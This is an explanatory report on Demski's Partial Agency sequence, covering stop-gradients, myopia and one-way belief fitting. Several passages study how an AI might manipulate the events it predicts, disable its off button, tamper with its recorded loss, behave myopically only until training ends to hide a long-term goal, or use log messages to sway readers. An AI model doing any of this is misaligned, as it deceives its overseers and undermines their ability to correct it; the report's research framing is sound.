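# "Stop-gradient" in Abram Demski's Partial Agency sequence

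## What a stop-gradient is and how the phrase entered alignment

A stop-gradient is an operation in machine-learning software that lets a calculation use a number while training treats that number as a constant, so training adjusts nothing in order to change it. Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, used the term more broadly in a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong. *Partial Agency* describes agents that could improve their results by several routes but optimise through only some of them. For example, when a weather forecaster's beliefs and the weather disagree, she revises her beliefs, although a change in the weather would close the gap just as well. Demski calls this partial agency, and he was puzzled about why anything that learns from its results would end up that way.

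### The operator

Training a neural network means adjusting a great many numbers, the parameters, until a single number called the loss, which measures the network's errors, is small. Gradient descent does this in small steps. For each parameter the software works out a derivative: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little and the others stayed put. The list of these derivatives is the gradient, and each step moves against it:

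θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. The software computes the derivatives in two passes. The forward pass computes the loss from the parameters. The backward pass works backward through that calculation using the chain rule, adding up the contributions of every path through which a parameter affects the loss.

A stop-gradient cuts one of those paths. The command is `stop_gradient` in TensorFlow and `torch.Tensor.detach` in PyTorch. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) define SG{f} as equal to f on the forward pass, with a gradient of zero on the backward pass.

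A function that returns its input unchanged has slope 1 everywhere, so no ordinary function can do this and also have slope 0. Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson make this point in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, the January 2023 post that carried the idea into work on AI prediction, and they treat the operator as a notational convention. Shen and colleagues show how to handle it with ordinary calculus. They replace each θ in the formula with Θ₁ where there is no stop-gradient and Θ₂ where there is one, which gives an ordinary function of two arguments, O[Θ₁, Θ₂]. They then differentiate with respect to Θ₁ alone, and only afterward set both arguments equal to θ.

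The result looks like a gradient and may not be one. *Smooth markets* (2020) has a two-parameter example that is small enough to check by hand:

f(w₁, w₂) = w₁ · SG(w₂) − (ε/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

Automatic differentiation returns the pair (w₂ − εw₁, −εw₂). Without the stop-gradient, the second entry would be w₁ − εw₂. If the returned pair were the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of the first entry with respect to w₂ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to w₁, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Here those derivatives are 1 and 0, so no function has this pair as its gradient, and the updates are not gradient ascent on any function. Shen and colleagues call such a direction a semi-gradient, a term from reinforcement learning, and warn that these updates can loop forever without making progress.

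Engineers still use the operator, often because training on the full gradient would do harm. In self-supervised learning, for example, a network learns to describe images or video without human labels. A common method is to cut two crops from the same picture, have the network turn each into a list of numbers, and train it to predict one list from the other. But the network can predict perfectly by giving every picture the same list, which makes the descriptions worthless. This failure is known as collapse. To prevent it, engineers put a stop-gradient on the list to be predicted. Each update then moves the prediction towards the target as if the target were fixed. The target still changes, because the same network computes it, but only as a side effect.

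Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, proved that for linear networks, minimising the original loss without a stop-gradient or a close relative of it always ends in collapse. They also proved that the procedure with the stop-gradient does not, in general, minimise the original loss or any other smooth function. In their experiments on video, the procedure did not seem to converge, although accuracy improved for part of the training.

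*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows the trade-off in a smaller experiment. A network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, learned representations of both the images and the ten labels. Without a stop-gradient, accuracy rose and then fell while the loss kept shrinking, and the smallest distance between any two labels' representations fell towards zero. With a stop-gradient, accuracy stayed high and that distance levelled off, but the loss never got as low. The curves come from single runs of 200 passes through the data, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a rare run might still collapse. In these runs, the network with the higher loss classified digits better because the loss partly rewarded moving the labels' representations together, which nobody wanted.

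### One choice, two channels

Suppose an agent chooses x, and its score depends on x both directly and through some other quantity y that responds to x. Write the score as f(x, y(x)). The chain rule gives

df/dx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y) · (dy/dx)

The term ∂f/∂x is the direct channel, the effect of changing x with y held fixed. The product is the indirect channel, the effect x has on the score by changing y. A stop-gradient on y replaces the score with f(x, SG{y(x)}), whose gradient is only ∂f/∂x, evaluated at the true current value of y.

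Suppose a skipper sets x nets in a small lake. Each net catches y boxes of fish and costs the equivalent of 2 boxes to run, so the profit is f = xy − 2x. Each extra net thins out the fish, so the catch per net is y = 10 − x. The direct term is y − 2. The indirect term is x · (−1), since each added net reduces every net's catch by one box. Substituting 10 − x for y, the two terms sum to 8 − 2x, which is zero at 4 nets. Each net then catches 6 boxes, and the profit reaches its maximum of 16.

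A skipper with a stop-gradient on the catch uses y − 2 alone as the derivative. At 4 nets this is 6 − 2 = 4, so adding more looks worthwhile. If the skipper changes the number of nets each season by half of the derivative, it goes 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and on towards 8, while the profit goes 16, 12, 7, 3.75 and on towards 0. Each step would raise the profit if the catch per net stayed the same. At 6 boxes a net, for example, going from 4 nets to 6 would raise it from 16 to 24. The number of nets settles at 8, where y has fallen to 2 and another net at that catch would not change the profit. This is a fixed point, meaning a choice that the skipper has no reason to change given the catch it produces, but it does not maximize the profit.

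(With a single variable one can always find some function that the stopped derivative climbs, here 8x − x²/2. It just isn't the profit. With two or more variables there may be no such function, as the example from *Smooth markets* shows.)

In the lake example, a skipper with a stop-gradient on the catch can still know its size and affect it. He counts the boxes every season and uses the right number in his calculations. He may even know that a ninth net would bring the catch down to one box each, but he gives that effect no weight when he chooses.

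A skipper who never counts his catch and believes each net will always bring in 10 boxes is worse off. His derivative is 10 − 2 = 8 however many nets he has, so he keeps adding them past 8 nets and into losses. A stop-gradient never produces this mistake, because it passes the value of y forward unchanged.

A skipper on an ocean catches 10 boxes per net however many nets he sets, so he cannot affect the catch per net. Then dy/dx is zero, the indirect term vanishes, and the full derivative equals the stopped one.

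A skipper who counts his boxes faithfully, but doesn't know that his own nets thin out the fish, will act exactly like the one with the stop-gradient. They differ in what they could predict, and this difference matters for Treutlein and Hudson, who study an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions but whose answers may influence events. They assume that the oracle models its influence correctly and still optimises only the prediction. They think the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence, and they prefer a stop-gradient where influence is unavoidable. They also suggest how an oracle might get a stop-gradient without anyone designing it. A system that learns from historical records cannot alter those records, so steering events through its predictions never improves its results during training, and it may never learn to do so, even if its later predictions do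 affect events.

"Stop-gradient" has an extended sense in that story, since nobody typed `detach`. In this sense, it can apply in two places. A training process may fail to reward a system for using some channel, or the system's own planning may leave the channel out. The formula is the same for both, but what is true of one is not necessarily true of the other.

### Three labels for one cluster

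Demski's September 2019 post opens with three names for the same phenomenon. "Evan" had been calling it myopia, "Scott" had been calling it stop-gradients, and Demski had been calling it directionality, though only in his head. He gives no surnames, but an earlier post identifies both people. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, published on 22 August 2019, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, posting as evhub (2019), used the image of a stop-gradient at some length and in a footnote thanked Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, for the analogy.

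Hubinger was writing about corrigibility, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. He imagined a trained model that plans by searching over its world model, and proposed that indifference to being switched off could take the form of a stop-gradient, a part of the world model that the search does not optimise through. To show that such agents need not be strange, he pointed out that any agent with preferences about the world itself will want to change its world model to fit the world, but not the other way round. Later he described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the question in front of it, and thought this could be "implemented as a stop gradient preventing any optimization outside of that domain".

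The link between myopia and stop-gradients was published before Demski's post, as was the one-way fit between beliefs and world that Demski calls directionality. Demski says, in effect, that Evan and Scott "have been calling" it by these names, which suggests that the terms were already used in conversation, so the dates of the posts are weak evidence about who thought of what. Demski's contribution was to present the three labels together as views of one cluster that nobody had yet defined, each suggesting a different way to make it exact.

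For "stop-gradients" the way in is game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. *Partial Agency* writes the strategy of one such player as

a* = argmax over a of f(a, a*)

that is, a* is whichever a makes f(a, a*) largest. The player's strategy enters the payoff twice. The first slot is what the player's actions bring about. The second is there because the other players know the strategy and adapt to it. The player maximises over the first slot and takes the second as given, which is why a* appears on both sides and one has to solve for a fixed point. In training terms, Demski remarks, the gradient goes through the first argument and not the second, and he calls this "a kind of mathematically weird thing to do". It is the formula from the lake again, with the other players in place of the fish. It is also O[Θ₁,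 Θ₂], the two-slot form in which Shen and colleagues would later define the software operator, so the analogy is closer than a loose metaphor would be.

A LessWrong user, Tetraspace Grouping, tried to formalise Demski's post and used the labels differently. In that version, a "myopic" agent chooses its step by evaluating R(x₀ + δx, y(x₀)), with y held fixed, but y then responds and the agent ends up at y(x₀ + δx). A "stop-gradient" agent chooses its step expecting y to respond, but y stays at y(x₀). In the lake example, the myopic agent is the skipper who ends up with 8 nets. The stop-gradient agent is a skipper who holds back to spare the fish in a lake where the fish don't react.

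In software, a quantity y under a stop-gradient still responds to parameter updates, because the next forward pass recomputes it from the new parameters. Only the choice of update ignores that response. Demski uses "stop-gradient" in this sense, as do Treutlein and Hudson, and this report does the same. It uses "myopia" for disregard of later questions or rewards, which overlaps with a stop-gradient but is not the same thing.

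Demski later collected the post with five others in a sequence, *Partial Agency*, whose page is dated 19 October 2019. The others are *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, *Random Thoughts on Predict-O-Matic*, *Defining Myopia*, *The Credit Assignment Problem* and *Bayesian Evolving-to-Extinction*. Demski lists an earlier essay, *Selection vs Control*, as background.

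## Partial agency: which effects an agent optimises through

In Demski's sense, a full agent uses every channel through which its choices affect what it wants. A partial agent ignores at least one of these channels, even though the channel is available and using it would help. Demski never defines the terms more strictly than this and works mostly by example. He introduces the *Partial Agency* sequence as an attempt to "disassemble my concept of agency".

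In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, offered a picture of full agency that Demski roughly accepted. In this picture, a learning algorithm sits outside the universe. It simulates all of history with the agent inside, scores the result, adjusts the agent and repeats this until no adjustment helps. Each run covers all of history, so every effect of the agent's behaviour counts, including what other people come to expect of it. Nobody can build this, because a real learner is part of the world it learns about. Demski suspects that full agency is an idealisation for other reasons too. An agent that cares little about the future can repeatedly lose money to a more patient trader, so patience looks like fuller agency. But for an agent with no preference for sooner over later, the sum of all future rewards may not be well defined.

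Demski saw his field as split over whether to remove barriers to full agency or add them. People who want agents to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma are removing barriers, while people who want a machine to leave its off button alone are adding them. He had belonged to the first camp, partly because he expected full agency to win out in the long run whatever engineers did. But it unsettled him that partial agency seemed to be exactly what we want for beliefs.

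### A game of chicken

A player at a Nash equilibrium ignores how the others respond to knowing his strategy, and this can lower his payoff, as in the game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go straight, each gets 0.

Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability q. Going straight against him earns 4(1 − q) on average, and swerving earns 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q. These are equal when q is one half. So if both drivers go straight half the time, neither can gain by changing alone, and each earns 2. This is the only symmetric equilibrium. (There are two lopsided ones, in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves.)

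Now suppose the other driver knows p, the probability that the first will go straight, and chooses his best response. If p is below one half, he goes straight, and the first driver earns 1 − p. If p is above one half, he swerves, and the first driver earns 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p. The first driver does best with p = 1, which earns 4.

The equilibrium player misses this because he holds the other driver's behaviour fixed. Against someone who goes straight half the time, every value of p earns exactly 2, so he sees no reason to change p. Demski calls the neglected channel "acausal" because the other driver responds to the strategy he knows about, not to the move itself. Neglecting it doesn't reduce the player's payoff if the other driver cannot know the strategy. If both drivers try to exploit it, both commit to going straight and earn 0, so it is hard to say what two full agents should do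 when they play each other.

### Fitting beliefs to the world

The Brier score, a common measure of a belief's inaccuracy, is (x − outcome)², where x is the probability someone gives an event and the outcome is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. Suppose a restaurant critic gives a 0.7 chance that a bistro will close by Christmas. Her score, or loss, will be 0.09 if it closes and 0.49 if it survives. She can lower her expected loss by looking at the bistro's accounts and revising her probability. She can also lower it by writing a review harsh enough to make the bistro close. Or she can steer her future beliefs towards easy subjects by forming opinions only about restaurants that have already closed.

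Only the first of these helps the bistro's owner decide whether to renew the lease, because he needs a number that depends on the state of his business. If the critic makes her forecasts come true, the number depends on which outcome was easier for her to arrange. An accuracy score doesn't measure whether an outcome is good, so she could score equally well by secretly rescuing the bistro or secretly ruining it. Demski adds that even a full agent seems to need beliefs that are adjusted to fit the world and not the reverse, since it can't change things effectively without knowing their current state.

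Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, by Konek and Levinstein, illustrates it with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter, the mistake is in his shopping, but if he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's record.

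Konek and Levinstein turn the metaphor into two calculations. Let c(w) be the probability a person gives to the world being w, and I(y, w) the inaccuracy of belief y in that world. To judge y as a state of mind, they compute

Σ c(w) · I(y, w)

To judge the act of coming to believe y, they replace c(w) with c(w‖y), the probability w would have if the person adopted y:

Σ c(w‖y) · I(y, w)

They don't speak of stop-gradients, but the first formula is the second with a stop-gradient on the world.

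The two calculations give different results when a belief affects the thing it is about. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his confidence that he will. If he treats the chance as fixed at x, his present confidence, the expected loss from believing y is x(1 − y)² + (1 − x)y². This is smallest when y = x, so Bob has no reason to revise his belief, whatever it is. If he counts the effect of the belief, the chance also becomes y, and the expected loss is y(1 − y). This is 0.25 when y = 0.5 and zero when y is 0 or 1, so by this calculation Bob should be certain, and being certain of falling is as good as being certain of landing safely.

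In another of Greaves's cases, Emily can lower her expected loss by believing something she can see is false. A child is playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she gives probability x to there being a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − x/2. If she believes her eyes, x is 1, each of the ten comes out with probability 1/2, and her expected loss is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she can bring herself to believe that no child is there, she loses 1 on that belief, but all ten children come out and she predicts this with certainty, so her total loss is 1.

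Konek and Levinstein hold that rational belief should be judged by the calculation that keeps the world fixed. If Emily wanted only accuracy, she would be right to take the bribe, but the resulting belief would still be irrational. Their argument for one-way fitting doesn't depend on how anyone learns. It doesn't help Bob, though, because every level of confidence passes their test.

LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* mentions an everyday case similar to Bob's, in which a person becomes more confident by believing that she is. Demski returned to such beliefs in November 2023 with FixDT (fixed-point decision theory), a name he credits to Garrabrant. A FixDT agent starts with a function b instead of probabilities. This function takes any probabilities p that the agent might adopt and returns the probabilities that would then be correct. The agent must choose a p for which b(p)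 = p, so that its belief is still correct once it holds it. If several beliefs meet this condition, it chooses the one with the best expected outcome according to its goals.

Where belief makes no difference to the facts, b returns the same answer for every p, and exactly one belief passes. For Bob, b(p) = p, so every belief passes, and he should be certain of success because he would rather be across. Emily has to refuse her bribe. The child is there whatever she believes, so the only beliefs that pass are certainty about that child and even odds on each of the others. (Some cases have no solution. If Alice's boss will promote her exactly when she thinks her chances are below one half, no belief of hers can be right. Demski avoids this by requiring b to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point.)

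The 2019 post treated the effect of a belief on the world as something a predictor should not optimise through. An agent in FixDT does optimise through it, but only to choose among beliefs that would each turn out accurate, and it chooses based on its goals, not its accuracy score. Demski extends this to ordinary actions. Suppose a robot's motor starts whenever the robot is more than 75% sure that the motor will start. The robot can then start the motor by expecting it to start. If all actions work like this, an agent that cut every path from its beliefs to the world could not act.

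Demski doubts that an agent could learn to act this way from scratch, because it only observes what happens under the belief it holds. Suppose the robot would be better off with the motor on, but it also gives some weight to a false hypothesis that the true probability is always half of what the robot believes. With enough weight on that hypothesis, "off" is the only belief that passes. The motor then stays off, as both the false hypothesis and the true one predict, so the robot never sees evidence that would correct its error.

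Demski thinks agents can learn fixed points that pull nearby beliefs towards them, but those may be the bad ones. He imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them, so that about 5% more runs happen than it forecasts. Honest reporters keep raising their numbers to catch up, and the runs keep multiplying. A forecast of no runs would also have been accurate, but any small departure from it grows. The network could instead lower its forecasts by 10%, but Demski objects that the numbers would then no longer be probabilities and that viewers could add the 10% back.

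### Values, off buttons and decision theories

Unlike with beliefs, when the world doesn't match an agent's desires, the agent changes the world rather than its desires. A hungry man looks for food, and would not take a pill that stopped him from minding hunger. Demski connects this with wireheading, in which an agent takes control of the signal that measures how well it is doing and sets it to the maximum.

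An agent with a stop-gradient on its off button optimises through its effects on the task, but not through its effects on whether anyone stops it. Suppose a machine scores 10 for finishing a job and there is a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off first. Its expected score is 8, and disabling the button would raise that to 10. With the stop-gradient, the machine treats the 20% as given. But it has no reason to protect the button either. If the shortest route to finishing cuts the button's wiring, the machine will take it, just as the skipper thins out the fish without meaning to. Demski hopes for a version of corrigibility as natural as the one-way fit of beliefs, but his post doesn't supply one.

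Demski also places the main theories of rational choice on this scale. Causal decision theorists weigh only what an act causes, while evidential decision theorists weigh everything the act is evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box or both the box and a thousand dollars beside it. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the box if it expected the player to take only the box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. A causal agent takes both, since its choice can't change what is in the box. An evidential agent takes only the box, because people who do that nearly always find the million dollars. Demski counts the evidential agent as less partial, since it recognises more channels.

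An example from Konek and Levinstein makes that ranking doubtful. A man with no memory wakes on a roof with a rifle, wanting a despot dead. Three other snipers are about to fire. His shot would raise the chance of a kill from roughly 48% to 49% if the guards have taken extra precautions, and from 99.9% to 99.98% if they haven't. But if he has the nerve to shoot, he is probably a vigilante whose plot the guards have already discovered, so his shooting is evidence that the precautions are in place and the despot will live. An agent who goes by the evidence holds his fire, although shooting would help either way. He doesn't seem to be using a channel the causal agent neglects, because holding fire does nothing to remove the guards.

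The last pair, updateful and updateless agents, differ in how they use information. Suppose a stranger who can predict people's behaviour tosses a fair coin. On tails he asks for $100. On heads he pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. An updateful agent considers only what it can gain now that the coin has landed tails, so it keeps its money. An updateless agent pays, because that policy looked best before the toss, with an average gain of $4,950. The updateful agent ignores what its policy does in cases it has already ruled out. Demski regards updatelessness as fuller agency, but in 2019 he knew of no way to apply it completely to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that could in principle be worked out by reasoning alone.

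An updateful agent may not stay updateful. Before the toss, it would sign a contract to pay on tails, and if it could rewrite itself, it would have the same reason to make itself pay. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time and sketch results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

### Whether these are one kind

Demski ended *Partial Agency* by conceding that the concept was "probably confused" and the division into partial and full "very crude". The two-slot formula can't separate partial from full agency, since it fits any choice that disregards something. A more useful test is whether the agent would score higher, on the measure it actually uses, if it took the neglected channel into account.

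The driver at the symmetric equilibrium would do better by his own standards if he optimised through the channel he ignores, provided the other driver knows his strategy and responds to it. The same is true of the machine with the off button and of a predictor scored only on accuracy. It is not true of the hungry man, who has considered the pill and rejected it because starving contentedly is a bad result by the wants he has now. Demski grants this about agents that refuse to wirehead, and says it might also be odd to call a myopic agent partial, since not caring about later is just a preference about time. For the decision theories, whether the agent would do better depends on what counts as influence and on whether outcomes are scored before or after the coin lands, and the theories differ on both.

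Shah thought that even belief was a poor example of partial agency. Optimising in both directions would mean minimising the gap between beliefs and reality by any available means, which nobody literally wants. People want accurate beliefs for the sake of something else, so accuracy is, in his terms, an instrumental goal and not a terminal one. He expected that distinction to explain more than the one between partial and full agency. On this view, the critic with other goals doesn't ruin the bistro because doing so would serve none of them.

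Demski agreed that accuracy is instrumental, and that this explains why people stop pursuing it when it "goes too far". He still wanted to know how to describe the pursuit, in which people change the map to fit the territory and never the reverse. He added that designers of learning algorithms in effect make predictive accuracy a terminal goal. Their training procedures reward a system for predicting the data and not for manipulating it, and we would want to know if some procedure did reward manipulation.

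Emily's case gives Demski some support. Even if she wants only accuracy, and wants it for its own sake, believing that there is no child in front of her still looks like a mistake. Shah could reply that it looks like one only because beliefs normally serve other purposes. That reply works for people, who have other purposes, but it doesn't explain why a network trained only to reduce its prediction errors wouldn't influence the data to make it easier to predict. For the network, the explanation has to be the way training assigns credit.

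## Does ordinary learning produce partial agents?

Partial agents are common, even though it seems training should eventually eliminate them. Training keeps whatever improves the score, and an agent that uses every channel should score at least as well as one that leaves some alone. In *Partial Agency*, Demski wondered how a selection process could reward success through only some channels, since it would seem unable to detect the others. His tentative answer is that learning methods match each piece of feedback to a particular piece of behaviour instead of rewarding total results, and the matching leaves out many of the channels.

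### Manipulators and parasites

Suppose a program forecasts each day whether a village bakery will sell out. On Saturday, the baker reads that day's forecast before deciding how much dough to prepare for Sunday. The chance of selling out is 50% on both days, unless the program gives Saturday more than a 65% chance. In that case, the baker prepares so much dough that Sunday's bread cannot run out. The forecast doesn't affect whether Saturday's bread sells out, because that bread is already on the shelves.

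The program's loss each day is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in nats. If it forecasts 50% on both days, it loses 0.69 nats a day, or 1.39 a weekend. If it exaggerates to 71% on Saturday, it loses 0.79 on average that day, but Sunday's outcome is then certain, so it loses nothing that day. A full agent that cared only about accuracy would exaggerate every week.

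Gradient descent doesn't push a network towards this. Saturday's update compares 71% with what happened and, on average, moves the forecast back towards 50%. Sunday's update takes Sunday's question as given, so it strengthens whatever produced the right answer on Sunday, but not the exaggeration that made the answer easy. The software differentiates only through its own calculation, and Saturday's forecast affects Sunday's sales through the baker, who isn't part of that calculation. The training therefore has a stop-gradient even though nobody wrote one into it.

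The same part of the network might produce both Saturday's exaggeration and Sunday's answer, in which case success on Sunday reinforces both behaviors. Demski thinks this arrangement is fragile. Other parts of the network, which he calls parasites, may be able to produce Sunday's easy answer equally well without incurring Saturday's loss, and they get a share of the credit.

The argument is cleanest for a Bayesian mixture, which averages the forecasts of many hypotheses according to their weights. After each outcome, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the outcome, then rescales. Demski gives no numbers, but the bakery supplies some. Let one hypothesis, the manipulator, forecast 71% on Saturdays, and let another, the parasite, forecast 50%. On Sundays both take account of what the baker has done and give the same forecast, so the odds between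 them don't move. On Saturdays the manipulator does worse by about 0.1 nats on average. If the odds start at 99 to 1 in its favour, then after n weekends they are typically about

99 · e^(−0.1n)

The odds become even when n = ln 99 / 0.1, or after about 46 weekends. The manipulation stops working sooner, after about 38 weekends, because the manipulator has too little weight to keep the mixture's forecast above 65%. Sundays become hard to predict again and the mixture's total loss goes up, even though every update applied Bayes' rule correctly.

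The calculation only works if the hypotheses include a parasite. Against a naive rival that forecasts 50% on both days, the manipulator loses 0.1 nats each Saturday but gains 0.69 each Sunday, so it wins easily. The parasite must also get the whole benefit, and manipulating must lower the manipulator's score in the round where it happens. If it doesn't, as when a predictor merely picks between two self-fulfilling forecasts, the parasite has no advantage. Finally, learning must last long enough. If the manipulator loses 0.001 nats a round, the parasite would need about 4,600 rounds to reach even odds.

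Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, can credit an action with rewards that come later. A program that got credit for the whole weekend would learn to exaggerate. But Demski thinks that even reinforcement learning is "basically episodic", because a learner has to try roughly the same thing repeatedly to find out what works. Engineers often restart the environment between attempts, or assume that it eventually returns to the same states. They also usually give later rewards less weight, so rewards far enough in the future have almost no effect.

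### Objections in the comments

Rohin Shah traced partial agency to the way learning algorithms treat their data. The algorithms usually assume that each data point is drawn independently from the same source. In supervised learning a data point is one question with its answer, and in reinforcement learning it is one episode. A single data point can't contain the whole history of the universe, so training ignores any influence that one data point has on another.

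Demski liked this at first but came to think that independence was irrelevant. His counterexample was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight at the start and predicts each observation from everything before it. It doesn't assume that data points are independent, but a parasite still overtakes a manipulator. The method scores each hypothesis without considering how much it contributed to the mixture's forecast, so the manipulator gets no extra credit for its influence. Shah replied that he had meant independence only as an especially clean case.

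Evan Hubinger raised two difficulties. First, leaving out a channel is mathematically odd, so full agents may be simpler than partial ones, and many learning methods favour simple solutions (Solomonoff induction does so explicitly). Second, a full agent might behave myopically in training because it discounts the future or is being deceptive, and training would keep it.

On simplicity, Demski answered that a manipulator that keeps sacrificing performance to manipulate will lose in the end, however much weight it starts with, so what learning converges to can be studied separately from what is common early on. That is fair for a theory, but real training stops at some point. He accepted the point about behaviour. The parasite argument works only if manipulation hurts the manipulator's performance during training, and an agent that behaves myopically until training is over avoids that loss.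 His post had already made an exception for inner optimisers, trained models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. Few other parts of a network would have the knowledge to exploit what an inner optimiser sets up, so the inner optimiser would keep getting the credit.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* presents a more recent version of Hubinger's point. It compares models that seek whatever training rewards, models that do so only to serve a hidden long-term goal, and patchworks of narrower motives. Training can favour the behaviour of all three about equally, so which one emerges depends on other things, such as simplicity. A single goal that applies everywhere is simple, but a model with a hidden goal also needs a way to check whether seeking reward still serves that goal. If the model never uses this mechanism in training, it may degrade.

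Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that the argument covers only effects on later questions. A capable enough model might still lower its loss on the current question by interfering with how the loss is recorded. Hubinger thought this unlikely, because a goal that refers to the recorded loss requires a complicated model of the computer the system runs on. Demski thought Hubinger was probably right but agreed with Dai about the logic, since ignoring later questions is a weaker condition than fitting beliefs to the world and never changing the world to fit beliefs.

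A user called Ofer suggested that evolutionary algorithms would escape the parasites. Such an algorithm keeps a population of models, copies the successful ones and deletes others. Ofer imagined a parameter that makes the next round easier to predict when its value is large. Ofer expected models with a large value to do well in that round and spread. Demski answered that every model in the population would benefit from the easier round, so the models that caused it would have no advantage. Ofer agreed and withdrew the argument.

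### Why action is harder to learn than prediction

If the bakery program forecasts a 50% chance that the bread will sell out, and it does, the program should have forecast a higher number. The baker can't tell from his profit what he should have done differently. If he bakes 200 loaves and makes £300 profit, he doesn't know what 220 loaves would have earned, or whether the profit came from today's baking or last month's advertising.

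Demski discusses this difference in *The Credit Assignment Problem* and calls it the gradient gap. Prediction gets a learning signal directly from observation, since moving towards what one observed is always an improvement. Action has no such signal, and the usual solution is to learn a prediction first. In actor-critic methods, for example, one component (the critic) learns to predict the total future reward, and the other (the actor) learns to take an action more often if the prediction rises after it. Policy-gradient methods can work without a critic by crediting a reward to every action that came before it and relying on the errors to cancel out. But this is much noisier, and as far as Demski could tell, it works only if the learner keeps returning to the same situations.

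So an agent seems to need two layers, one that learns to predict and one that learns to act using the predictions. Demski finds this inelegant, but he sees a danger in merging them. In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland started work on systems made of many small rules that paid each other. In an early scheme, a rule that produced a good result received a payment and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Rules could collect payments by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. These parasites ruined the learning, unlike the ones in the bakery, which keep the forecasts accurate. Demski fears something similar could happen if practical goals could affect how an agent assigns credit to its beliefs.

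Demski conjectured in an earlier post that no learning scheme rewards full agency, meaning that none eventually teaches an agent to take every gain available to it. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, he argued that this would follow if learning to act always requires a predictive model, learned or built in, and if relying on a model always produces some form of myopia. He labelled the essay "slightly crazy" and did not say he was highly confident in either claim.

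Evolution is a counterexample to the claim that learning to act needs a model. Reproductive success directly determines which genomes spread, without any prediction. An animal can't learn from that signal during its own life, though, because the signal consists of some animals dying and others surviving. Demski also thinks evolution is myopic in its own way, so it fits the conjecture even if it contradicts one of the claims supporting it.

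If engineers can simulate an environment and restart it, they can score complete runs and select for everything that affects the total. Demski grants that this allows full optimisation within the simulation. His conjecture is about agents that have to learn as they go, in a world that can't be restarted. He saw a reason to doubt it even for these agents, because an agent whose aims conflict over time has an incentive to make itself more consistent. Training might therefore only have to bring it close enough to full agency for it to become a full agent on its own.

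### When a hypothesis gains by spoiling the others' forecasts

In the cases so far, parasites have kept manipulation in check because everyone shares the benefit. Demski later described a case in which the benefit is private. Suppose the hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture can also write messages in a diagnostic log, and that people read the log, giving more weight to the more probable hypotheses. A message that made the world easier to predict would help every hypothesis, so Bayes' rule wouldn't favour its author. But a message that makes people do something the other hypotheses don't predict can give its author an advantage over them.

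Suppose a message in the bakery's log persuades the baker to close early one day. The hypothesis that produced the message gave this a probability of 95%, and the others gave it 5%. The early closing multiplies that hypothesis's odds by 19. If its odds started at 1 to 99, two such events would bring them to about 3.6 to 1 in its favour. The parasite needed 46 weekends to reach even odds. The mixture forecasts these events badly because most of its weight is on hypotheses that gave them a low probability.

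Demski compares this to a species evolving to extinction. A gene that makes the air slightly toxic will spread if its carriers suffer a little less than everyone else, even if the whole population shrinks. Bayes' rule, like natural selection, favours whatever does better than its rivals. It normally improves the mixture's forecasts too, but only because hypotheses normally can't make each other less accurate. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies a similar test to AI training. It predicts how strongly training selects a pattern of thinking by working out how far the pattern's actions cause its own later influence. By this test, writing the message greatly increases its author's influence, while making Sunday easy for everybody doesn't increase the manipulator's influence relative to the parasite's.

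The example doesn't require the log, because the hypotheses can also affect each other when people act on the forecasts themselves. The trick does depend on the other hypotheses failing to predict the baker's reaction, since any that predicted it would share the gain. It is also less clear that anything like this happens in gradient descent, which adjusts one network instead of reweighting a fixed set of competing hypotheses. Demski gives an artificial example in which a network affects its loss through a route that the gradient ignores, and the parameters just cycle.

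Learning can therefore leave a channel unused and still not be harmless. The mixture with the log is still a partial agent, because it fails to reduce its own total loss, but it interferes with the world, which one would not want a predictor to do.

### Testing whether selection reopens a channel

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learners start to exploit their influence over their own future data. They built two very simple tasks in which a learner could do better later by doing worse now. A learner passed if it didn't make this trade.

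In the prediction task, a learner had to predict two random numbers, both centred on zero, so the best prediction was zero for each. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other became perfectly predictable on the next step. In the action task, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. Always cooperating would average zero points a round, and always defecting would average minus a half. Training counted only the current round's reward, so a properly myopic agent should defect.

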